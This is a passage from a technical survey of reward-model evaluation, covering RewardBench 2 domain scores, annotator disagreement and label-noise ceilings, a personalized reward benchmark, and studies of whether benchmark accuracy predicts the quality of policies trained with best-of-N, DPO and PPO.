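| Skywork preferences | 62.9 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 |

Skywork's data adds 22 points on Focus and costs 11 on Factuality. The same data had already raised scores on RewardBench's Chat Hard, whose off-topic answers look much like the ones in Focus. A high Focus score may therefore show that a reward model has seen many planted errors of this type. (Each row is the best of several training runs, chosen by its average on the benchmark itself, so the figures are slightly flattering.)

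The base model matters more in mathematics. With either Skywork's data or both sets, a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct gets 71.6%, against 69.9% for one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The difference is only three problems, but the Qwen model is a tenth of the size. Qwen's models are strong at mathematics, and this ability seems to carry over to the reward models built on them. Similarly, the later versions of Tulu 3 are worse at safety than the first, and so are the reward models built on them.

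Ties scores depend on model size and training data, which hardly affect scores in the other domains. A Tulu model trained on both preference sets scores 60.6% with 8 billion parameters and 83.1% with 70 billion. A model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scores 62.4% when trained on one set, 56.0% on the other, and 87.6% on both. Malik and colleagues don't explain this jump. The margin test is all or nothing, so a modest change in the gaps between scores might turn many near misses into passes.

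Newer results come mostly from papers that test their own methods. On the five domains other than Ties, Yue and colleagues report an average of 68.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge without special instructions, and 86.8% with instructions that their method develops from 100 items per domain. The best model in the 2025 table averages 84.7% on the same domains, but over all the items rather than only those that Yue and colleagues held back for testing.

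Where the instructions help is informative. DeepSeek's score rises by only 4 points on Focus but by 28 on Safety, from 68.0% to 96.4%. It seems unlikely that a strong model couldn't recognise a refusal until it had instructions. More probably it didn't know which requests this benchmark wants refused, and a hundred labelled examples were enough to convey the rule. The Safety labels are consistent enough to learn, then, but a judge with different views on homemade tattoo guns will lose points for them. (Some commercial models may also lose Safety points because the provider's filter blocks the request.)

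RewardBench 2 as a whole is still unsaturated, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page. But scores on Safety and Focus have little room left to improve, and most of the remaining differences between leading models come from precise instructions, mathematics and factual questions. The page's item-by-item results cover 188 models and 1,824 of the items, and about 2% of the entries are ties with partial credit.

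### One set of scores, two winners

A comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a purpose-built reward model, shows how much depends on the leaderboard's equal weights.

| Domain | Items | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | QRM-Gemma-2-27B (%) | Gemini's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 75.5 | 78.5 | −3.0 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 61.9 | 37.2 | 24.7 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 89.8 | 70.0 | 19.8 |
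| Safety | 450 | 88.1 | 95.8 | −7.7 |
| Focus | 495 | 80.5 | 95.4 | −14.9 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.1 | 83.2 | −2.1 |
| Average, equal weights | | 79.5 | 76.7 | 2.8 |
| Average, weighted by items | | 80.4 | 83.0 | −2.6 |

Gemini wins only two of the six domains, precise instructions and mathematics, but by wide margins. Together, these domains make up a third of the score when all domains count equally and 18% when all items count equally. The two models tie when precise instructions and mathematics get about 24% of the weight, split equally between both, and the other four domains share the rest.

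The item counts mostly reflect how many items survived the filters, not what users ask. The mathematics subset is small because each problem needed a right answer, three wrong ones and a person's approval. Weighting the subsets equally comes no closer to anyone's real needs. Someone choosing a reward model for a homework helper would do better to set weights for that purpose, and Gemini would win under most such weightings. QRM-Gemma looks better for general conversation with few strict rules, and it costs far less to run than a large judge model that writes out its reasoning.

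### What leaving out contested items costs

Yue and colleagues presumably leave out Ties because their judges pick the best answer from a list. A Ties question can have more than 20 answers, and the project's code accepts only a separate rating for each, according to the instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. Among the 21 models in the 2025 table, leaving out Ties moves Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B from 13th place to 7th and drops the best reward model that Malik and colleagues trained, built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, from 11th to 16th.

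It also removes the only penalty for arbitrary preferences. Every item in the other domains has one right answer, so a reward model like Choosy could get full marks on them. Its preference for red over indigo would show up only later, when the answers of a policy trained with Choosy had become monotonous.

The factual items that the two judges disagreed on are a harder case. At a 30% discard rate, Malik and colleagues must have removed about 200 of them. Keeping them with GPT-4o's labels would have been a mistake, since many of those labels may be wrong. A reward model that matched 80% of the labels on the surviving items and 50% on the discarded ones would score 71% on the whole set, and nobody could tell how much of the 9-point drop came from the model's errors and how much from wrong labels. But a reward model in use has to score every answer a policy writes, including answers to questions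 on which GPT-4o and Claude disagree. Since the filter removes difficult questions along with ambiguous ones, a Factuality score of 85% measures performance on an easier task than the one the model faces in use.

The same applies to the excluded safety categories. Users will keep asking chatbots for opinions on subjective matters and treating them as people. A reward model will score some replies to these requests higher than others, and training will pass that preference on to the policy. A benchmark could usefully measure how far apart a reward model scores replies that reasonable people disagree about, much as the margin test does for colours, without having to establish which reply is right. To build such a test, researchers would need to know which replies people disagree about, and they can't learn that from one label per item.

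## Datasets with several annotators: what disagreement does to a score

A benchmark with one label per item doesn't show how many people would have picked the other answer. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections of human preferences, keep several people's verdicts on the same pair, so they can be used to estimate how much of a reward model's shortfall comes from disagreement among the annotators.

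### The highest score a model can reach

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$, and the label comes from one annotator picked at random. A reward model that scores $A$ higher matches the label with probability $p$, and one that scores $B$ higher matches it with probability $1-p$. No model can expect to do better than the larger of these, so the ceiling for a benchmark of $N$ pairs is

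$$\text{Ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

If annotators split evenly on 30% of the pairs and 90 to 10 on the other 70%, a reward model's highest possible expected accuracy against a single annotator's labels is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9$, or 78%.

This is higher than the rate at which people agree with one another. Two annotators give the same verdict with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which averages 72.4% in the example. A reward model can beat that figure because it can rank the majority's choice first every time, whereas any one person is sometimes in the minority. When a paper gives only the average agreement $g$, the ceiling lies in the range

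$$g \;\le\; \text{Ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2g-1}}{2}$$

If each pair is labeled by one person, the highest accuracy a reward model can expect depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. This ceiling is lowest, and equal to the rate at which annotators agree, if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. It is highest if every pair splits people in the same proportion. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, so the ceiling for a model scored against one labeler's verdict per pair was between 73% and 84%. This range may also explain why a few reward models beat the 60% to 70% limit that Lambert and colleagues give for RewardBench's older test sets. If those figures are agreement rates, the ceiling could be as high as 72% for 60% agreement and 82% for 70% agreement.

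Taking the majority verdict of several annotators raises the ceiling, but only on some pairs.

| Annotators per pair | Ceiling on 90–10 pairs (%) | Ceiling on even pairs (%) | Ceiling on the whole example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 78 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 50 | 83.0 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 50 | 84.4 |
| Very many | 100 | 50 | 85 |

Extra votes soon settle the lopsided pairs. On the evenly split ones the majority label remains a coin flip, however many people vote.

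### What random label errors do

Label noise has a similar effect. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which a reward model picks the answer that really is better, and let a share $e$ of the labels be wrong at random. The model matches the label if it is right and the label is right, or if both are wrong:

$$\text{Measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

With a quarter of the labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 70%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65%. The models keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5, which takes more data to detect. If the two models answer separate sets of items, about 100 items each are enough to make the gap between 90% and 80% significant at the 5% level, while the gap between 70% and 65% needs almost 700 each. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, a perfect model scores $1-e$. This is the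 same ceiling that annotator disagreement sets when the minority's votes are counted as errors.

One can solve the formula for the true accuracy, but the result is very sensitive to $e$. A measured accuracy of 66% corresponds to a true accuracy of 77% if 20% of the labels are wrong, 82% if 25% are, and 90% if 30% are.

The formula also assumes that the annotators' errors are unrelated to the reward models' errors. If annotators mislabel a quarter of the pairs because they favor the longer answer, a reward model with exactly the same bias would be right on 75% of the pairs but score 100%, while a perfect model would score 75%. Random noise narrows the gaps between models' scores, but a bias that annotators share with some of the models can reverse the ranking.

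Random errors do less harm in training data. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of training pairs and found that reward models were fairly robust. As the noise increased, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but their accuracy changed little at first. This is expected under the Bradley-Terry model. If 90% of people prefer an answer and a quarter of the labels are flipped, the answer still wins 70% of the time, so the best-fitting score gap falls from 2.2 to 0.85 but still favours that answer.

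### Why annotators disagree

MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two people screened for expertise judged each pair, and they could call a preference slight or clear, or declare a tie. For HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of each answer on its own from 1 to 5, and the difference between two answers' scores gives the preference. Most of the requests in both datasets come from real users.

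*Diverging Preferences* counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
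| The prompt allows several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20 | 32 |
| Taste in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16 | 0 |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4 | 4 |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in the answers | 14 | 24 |

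The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", for example, allows several readings, and both answers to it are reasonable. In one, the model introduces itself as a database, and in the other it prints a command prompt and waits for input.

Most of these pairs are ambiguous in the sense used for benchmark items. The exception is the last row, where an annotator may have missed a mistake that a more careful reader would catch, though people can also notice the same mistake and disagree about how much it matters. In HelpSteer2, an error plays a part in about a quarter of the diverging pairs, so not every split vote should be treated as a matter of taste. The shares are approximate, since three of the researchers agreed moderately (kappa just under 0.6) when they independently assigned causes to 50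 new pairs from each dataset.

### How reward models score split pairs

When annotators split evenly between two answers, an ideal reward model would give both answers nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues trained two models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on MultiPref, one on the majority label for each pair and one on each annotator's label separately. They converted each model's score gaps on 500 held-out pairs into Bradley-Terry probabilities for the answer it scored higher.

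| Kind of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Both answers had clear supporters | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Training on every label made the model less confident in every row, but it was still about as confident on the diverging pairs as on those where nobody opposed the majority's choice. Both models were most confident in the last row, which covers only 74 pairs. One plausible reason is that when both answers have clear supporters, they often differ in an obvious way, such as 356 words against 53, and the reward model has learned to respond to that difference.

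The same weakness appears when a small gap is used to predict that annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their two models reached 0.46 and 0.44. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leader on RewardBench, reached 0.49. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia reached 0.40, so it tended to separate contested pairs more widely than agreed ones. These models match 64% to 66% of individual annotators' labels, so their accuracy doesn't reveal the weakness.

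Judge models, which can declare a tie in words, did no better on MultiPref. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. Where people were divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

### Whose verdict counts

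A team also chooses which annotators to hire. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers' and experts' labels on the same pairs in MultiPref. It also compared votes from MT-Bench's creators and recruited experts on the 292 items that both groups had judged.

Each MultiPref group has only two people, so there is often no majority. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs. Some rule has to turn a split group into a label, and the result depends heavily on the rule. If every internal split counts as a tie, the two groups name opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs. If a split goes to the answer listed first whenever either person chose it, they name opposite winners on 29.8%. Jha therefore relies on the 2,885 pairs where both groups were unanimous. On these, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting ties, and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The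 MT-Bench figures are similar, at 30.5% and 8.5%.

Much of the 9.2% disagreement between experts and the crowd might reflect differences between individuals rather than expertise. Suppose all four annotators came from a single population in which, for each pair, 82% of people preferred the same answer. Where the two annotators within each group agreed, the groups would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Showing that expertise matters would require comparing disagreement between the groups with disagreement within them.

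Some evidence suggests that the crowd and the experts differ. All three judge models Jha tested matched the crowd's labels more often than the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Noisier expert labels would also produce such a difference. Jha considered this explanation but withdrew it, because it predicts the widest difference for the most consistent judge and the results showed the opposite.

None of this disagreement changed the ranking of the six language models in either dataset. The experts' labels and the crowd's labels put them in the same order, because label changes in a model's favour largely cancel those against it. Jha shows how little comfort to take from that. Switching groups moves each model's win rate by a typical 1.9 points, so the gap between two models changes by about 2.6. If the gap is $d$ points, the chance that they trade places is

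$$\Phi\left(\frac{-d}{2.6}\right)$$

Two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. They happened not to. Spreading more models evenly over the same range of win rates leaves less room between neighbours:

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours (points) | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.9997 |

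Jha trusts this projection because resampling the real data also displaced a model 28% of the time. That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 0.28 in the table assumes six evenly spaced models. The real gaps are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the same calculation with those gaps gives about 0.6. The exact probabilities are uncertain, but any reasonable version of the calculation shows that the ranking on a crowded leaderboard depends on who did the labelling.

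These are leaderboards of language models. A reward model benchmark uses each label individually, so reversing 9.2% of the labels could change a reward model's accuracy by up to 9.2 points. Jha did not test how often this would reorder reward models.

### Published estimates of noise

Researchers have estimated the noise in preference data by comparing annotators and by looking for labels that seem out of place. *DMoERM* (2024) reports that annotators usually agree 60% to 75% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* cites 76% agreement for summaries and 73% for general instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers and their hired labelers agreed 77% of the time in an early OpenAI project. By the formula above, 60% agreement puts the ceiling between 60% and 72%, and 77% agreement puts it between 77% and 87%.

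Annotators can disagree without preferring opposite answers. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and outside hires judged 209 pairs and could answer "same". The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. In most of the rest, one group picked a winner and the other answered "same". Jha's unanimous pairs show the same pattern to a lesser degree. When annotators have to pick a winner, many of these mild disagreements are recorded as votes that look the same as strong preferences.

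Agreement depends on the instructions too. For *DMoERM*, three annotators compared pieces of writing either directly or after scoring five qualities, such as readability and logic. They agreed more often when they scored the qualities first.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when it conflicts with a trained model's confident prediction.

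| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4 |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6 |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 39.0 |
| SHP | People | 47.8 |

Pan and colleagues call these figures estimated noise ratios, but they can't be error rates for pairs. If 39% of Anthropic's labels were randomly wrong, a perfect reward model would match 61% of them, and for SHP it would match 52%. On RewardBench's versions of these sets, reward models have reached 75.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 80.9% on SHP. (RewardBench kept only the SHP pairs with a wider gap in ratings, so its labels are probably cleaner, though hardly by that much.)

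The method may be responsible. Pan and colleagues work with individually rated answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons. Converting "chosen" to "good" and "rejected" to "bad" would make the better of two poor answers look mislabelled, even though the comparison was right. Poor labels can also produce a low figure. If a language model always rated longer answers higher, its labels would be easy to predict, and Cleanlab would flag almost none of them.

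### Different tastes or wavering ones

If 73% of votes go to answer $A$, perhaps 73 people in 100 always prefer it and 27 never do, or perhaps everyone wavers and would pick $A$ 73% of the time. Collecting one vote per person can't distinguish these two cases, which need different remedies.

| | Firm but different tastes | Everyone wavers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for $A$ (%) | 73 | 73 |
| Two people agree (%) | 61 | 61 |
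| One person agrees with themselves later (%) | 100 | 61 |
| Best accuracy without knowing the user (%) | 73 | 73 |
| Best accuracy knowing the user (%) | 100 | 73 |

Personalisation can help only in the left-hand column. Telling the columns apart requires asking the same people again, which few preference datasets do.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the field has neglected the right-hand column. They draw on decades of survey research, which has found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers can be close to random when they are asked again a few months later. They divide annotations into genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, answers with no preference behind them, and answers that reflect faults in the questionnaire. Repeating a question won't always expose such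 a fault. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may answer consistently even though they are rating different things.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some close majorities would flip whichever raters were removed, so the 18.6% figure probably overstates the effect of inconsistency. The researchers also accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer usually reflect stable preferences. Their warning applies mainly to questions of value, where a dataset with a single vote per item also gives the least guidance.

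### A benchmark where the label depends on the user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test for the left-hand column. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, on arts, lifestyle and society. The questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that also includes each user's earlier questions and a list of about five things the user wanted from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote a chosen and a rejected answer to each question. It had instructions to follow the list in the chosen answer and to avoid the listed items in the rejected one.

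The design is meant to hold general quality constant. Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5, and an additional checker oversaw rewrites of those that fell short.

| Average rating, lowest to highest of the three topics | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the user's list | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

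The chosen answers score higher on every general measure, by 0.4 to 0.7 points for helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues describe the general quality of the two answers as equivalent. The difference in fit to the user is much larger, but the differences in general quality matter because the main results come from reward models that were given no information about the user. The researchers left out the user's history, reasoning that ordinary reward models are not trained to use it.

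| Reward model | Arts (%) | Lifestyle (%) | Society (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (judge) | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (judge) | 67.3 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 48.5 | 59.0 | 55.8 |

A model that can't tell who is asking can't use personal taste, so it must be relying on something general when it scores above 50%. Ma and colleagues give this explanation, noting that many users want what most people want, such as clear and practical advice. The scores in the table therefore measure how well general preferences predict these users' lists, and provide little evidence of how well a reward model adapts to a person. Style may also help. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" picked the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time,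 although it had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark.

With the user's list in its prompt, Gemini 3 Flash scores 97.8% to 99.1%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the labels are unambiguous once the user's needs are known. The labels are at least unambiguous relative to the list, but the same model had written the answers from those lists, and the users never compared the two answers.

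Inferring the list from a user's history is much harder. Pasting the history into the prompt lowered the scores of ordinary reward models. Using a separate model trained to predict the list from the history reversed the drop and often raised scores above their original level. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of personalised reward model, each with and without user information. The information helped in 12 of 15 comparisons on an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 of 15 on a 3-billion-parameter one.

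The paper also tests whether the benchmark predicts results in use. It used each of six reward models to select the best of 16 answers from a small policy and then to train the policy with PPO. A judge model scored the results using the users' lists. On all four of the paper's measures, the benchmark's ranking of the six models was closer to the judge's ranking than the rankings from two older sets of personalised preferences were. But the Spearman correlation between the benchmark's ranking and the judge's was only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. A random ordering of six models would produce a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

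Most of the mismatch comes from one model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, which has the lowest accuracy of the six, not much better than guessing, but came second in both uses. The benchmark correctly ranked the winner, InternLM2-7B-Reward, first. This explains the benchmark's most impressive figure, an NDCG score of 0.92, because getting the top place right earns two-thirds of the available credit on that measure.

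The correlation is computed from six models. Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy is measured on roughly a thousand pairs, but more pairs make each accuracy more precise without adding models to the correlation. The PPO runs also had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and in 7 of the 18 combinations of reward model and topic, the trained policy scored below the untrained one. The ranking from those runs may partly reflect which reward models happened to still work without that penalty.

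### Removing, averaging or modelling disagreement

A benchmark's designers can drop contested pairs. In the opening example, dropping exactly the evenly split 30% would raise the ceiling on single votes from 78% to 90%. In practice, the designers have to guess from a handful of votes which pairs are contested. If they keep only the pairs on which four annotators are unanimous, they discard half the data, including a third of the 90–10 pairs, and 7.5% of what remains is still evenly split. The ceiling on the remaining labels is about 96%.

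Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use judge models, and tried this on WildBench. They used a reward model to find its 50 most divisive prompts, read them, and found that 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. The judge preferred compliance in all 21, which penalises a chatbot whose developers made a defensible decision to have it refuse. Removing such prompts makes the comparison fairer, but the benchmark then no longer covers requests that users will go on making. RewardBench 2 has the same drawback because it discards contested items. The case for removal is weaker in training, since the RLHF survey reports that leaving out low-confidence pairs generally didn't improve reward models.

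Averaging keeps every pair and uses the majority label. It works well when disagreement comes from careless mistakes, because several people rarely make the same one. On matters of taste, it discards the information that the extra annotators supplied, since a 3–1 vote gets the same label as a 4–0 vote. Someone who wants a reward model for the typical user can accept that loss. Even then, vote shares are a better target than majorities, because the Brier score and log loss can use them. But a share based on four votes is a rough estimate, because four votes split 3–1 or 1–3 half the time when opinion is evenly divided.

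Modelling the disagreement means that the reward model predicts it. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer instead of a single score. The gap between two answers then follows a bell curve,

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

where $\rho$ allows for people judging similar answers alike. A gap within 0.5 of zero stands for a tie, and one beyond 1.5 for a clear preference. Take two pairs whose means are equal. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.3, the formula predicts that 90% of people will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% clear preferences, half in each direction. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a gap of zero.

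This version matched annotators' labels as often as an ordinary reward model did, and raised the area under the ROC curve for spotting divergence on MultiPref from 0.46 to 0.62. A related design, which predicts the spread of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings, reached 0.65 on that dataset but lost about two points of accuracy. A detector this weak would still miss many contested pairs or flag many uncontested ones.

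Knowing how strongly people agree can also make an ordinary reward model better. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained one to give wider score gaps to MultiPref pairs with stronger agreement. If $s_1$ is the gap on a 4–0 pair and $s_2$ the gap on a 3–1 pair, each measured in favour of the majority's choice, training maximises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

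Gaps of 2 and 1 give 0.49, and wrongly reversing them gives 0.22, although both versions rank every answer correctly. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for both. The method added 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, averaged over 30 training runs. Using the annotators' own ratings of a preference as slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. So votes from several people carried information that a single annotator's stated confidence did not.

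Benchmarks would probably be most useful if they kept every annotator's label and scored accuracy on the pairs where people agree separately from the size of the score gap on the pairs where they don't. Four votes per pair are enough to start. In the opening example, a 2–2 result would occur on 38% of the evenly split pairs and 5% of the 90–10 pairs, so about three-quarters of the 2–2 pairs would be evenly split ones, on which no reward model should have a strong preference.

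## Whether benchmark scores predict the models trained on them

The direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and measure the policy's quality. This takes a full training run, and often thousands of human votes, for every candidate. A benchmark just requires scoring a fixed set of answers, but it is a useful substitute only if reward models with higher scores also produce better policies. Researchers have tested this with best-of-N sampling, DPO and PPO. Their results depend heavily on how strongly the method optimizes for reward and on which reward models they compare.

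### Ten reward models with known errors

The shortfall caused by an imperfect reward model is hard to measure exactly because people can't judge every answer a policy might write. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using one reward model, which they call the golden reward model, in place of human preferences. They treat the other reward models as imperfect copies of it, or proxies.

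They combined about 112,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets and made ten versions of the training set, reversing a different share of the labels in each. They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on each version to produce ten reward models. Each model served in turn as the golden model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. A proxy's accuracy is the share of RewardBench pairs that it orders the same way as the golden model. RewardBench's own labels aren't used, so annotator disagreement can't affect the result.

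*Policy regret* is the improvement a policy misses because it learned from the proxy. Let $J$ be the average golden score of a policy's answers, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised with the proxy, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised with the golden model under the same settings. Wen and colleagues compute

$$\text{Share of the gain achieved} = \frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

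If the starting policy averages 2, golden training takes it to 6 and proxy training takes it to 5, the share is 0.75 and a quarter of the possible gain is lost. A negative share means that training made the policy worse. (The paper calls this measure the normalised drop ratio, although higher values are better.)

The next table shows how well accuracy predicted this share for best-of-N sampling with 1,280 answers per prompt and for PPO without a KL penalty.

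| Measure of agreement | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row measures how well a developer would do by choosing the policy trained on the most accurate proxy. It averages 1 divided by that policy's rank among the nine. Always picking the best policy would give 1, and picking at random would give 0.31. By this measure, choosing by accuracy is much better than guessing, but it often misses the best policy.

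The 90 combinations provide less evidence than 90 independent trials because they come from only ten reward models. PPO results also seem to vary between runs. An appendix reports a Spearman correlation of 0.48, not 0.61, for what it describes as the same reward models with no KL penalty. There, the correlation rises to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, while the mean reciprocal rank falls from 0.52 to 0.40. A moderate penalty may make training more stable and so easier to predict, but it also limits how much the best reward model can outperform the others.

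### Why equal accuracy led to different regret

Some proxies with almost the same accuracy produced policies of very different quality. To explain this, Wen and colleagues start from the simplest kind of error, in which the proxy's score is the golden score plus independent random noise. If both follow bell curves, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ for the golden scores and $\sigma^2$ for the noise, then only a fraction

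$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}$$

of any gain in the proxy's score is real. The rest comes from selecting answers whose noise happened to be high. The paper solves the link between $d$ and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple form, with the angle in degrees:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{180^\circ}$$

| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Share of the score gain that is real (%) |
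|---|---|
| 60 | 10 |
| 70 | 35 |
| 75 | 50 |
| 80 | 65 |
| 90 | 90 |

If all errors were of this kind, any two reward models with the same accuracy would waste the same share of the gain, and stronger optimisation would never make the policy worse. In the experiment, however, when the model trained on 15% reversed labels served as the golden one, golden scores fell noticeably for nearly every proxy as best-of-N sampling drew more answers. They hardly fell when the golden model was the one trained on unaltered labels.

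The errors must therefore have a pattern that accuracy doesn't capture. Suppose ten answers have true qualities from 1 to 10, which gives 45 pairs. One reward model, Muddled, reverses the order within the four worst answers and within the next three, but otherwise ranks the answers correctly. Another, Fooled, puts the worst answer first and orders the rest correctly. Each gets nine pairs wrong.

| | Pairwise accuracy | Share of the gain, best of two | Share of the gain, best of ten |
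|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 80% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fooled | 80% | 0.45 | −1.00 |

The reward models Muddled and Fooled both help when there are two answers to choose from. When all ten are available, Muddled gives its highest score to the best answer, while Fooled gives its highest score to the worst. Accuracy weights every pair equally, but strong optimisation depends mainly on the answers that score highest.

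Wen and colleagues found signs of the same thing when they built test sets from answers of different ranks. The most predictive test pairs for best-of-N sampling contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO, which they describe as the more aggressive method, contained a very good answer and a middling one. On this evidence, a benchmark whose rejected answers are all plainly bad would predict PPO results poorly.

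Other changes to the test set mattered less. Replacing RewardBench's original answers with answers from the policy's own model raised the Spearman correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised both correlations by 0.02 to 0.03. Calibration, or how well score gaps match the observed frequency of correct choices, barely predicted policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. Well-calibrated scores may still be useful for representing disagreement.

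This design isolates the effect of reward model errors because everything else stays the same. It can't show how real reward models compare, since those seldom differ only in their share of reversed labels. In another test with best-of-N sampling, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of data and found a much weaker correlation than among reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. They also scored publicly available reward models on RewardBench and used each to pick the best of 32 answers on MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge. Higher RewardBench scores generally went with better answers, but models with similar scores again gave uneven results.

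### Nine policies and 12,190 human votes

Frick and colleagues used people instead of a golden model to judge the outcome. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, changing only the reward model.

For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting policy wrote 16 answers. The answer a reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and one at a randomly drawn rank, the same for all nine reward models, became the rejected answer. DPO then trained one policy on each reward model's 8,000 pairs. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on the policies over six days in September 2024, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes gave each policy an Arena score.

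| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's votes (%) | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers (%) | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 1216 |
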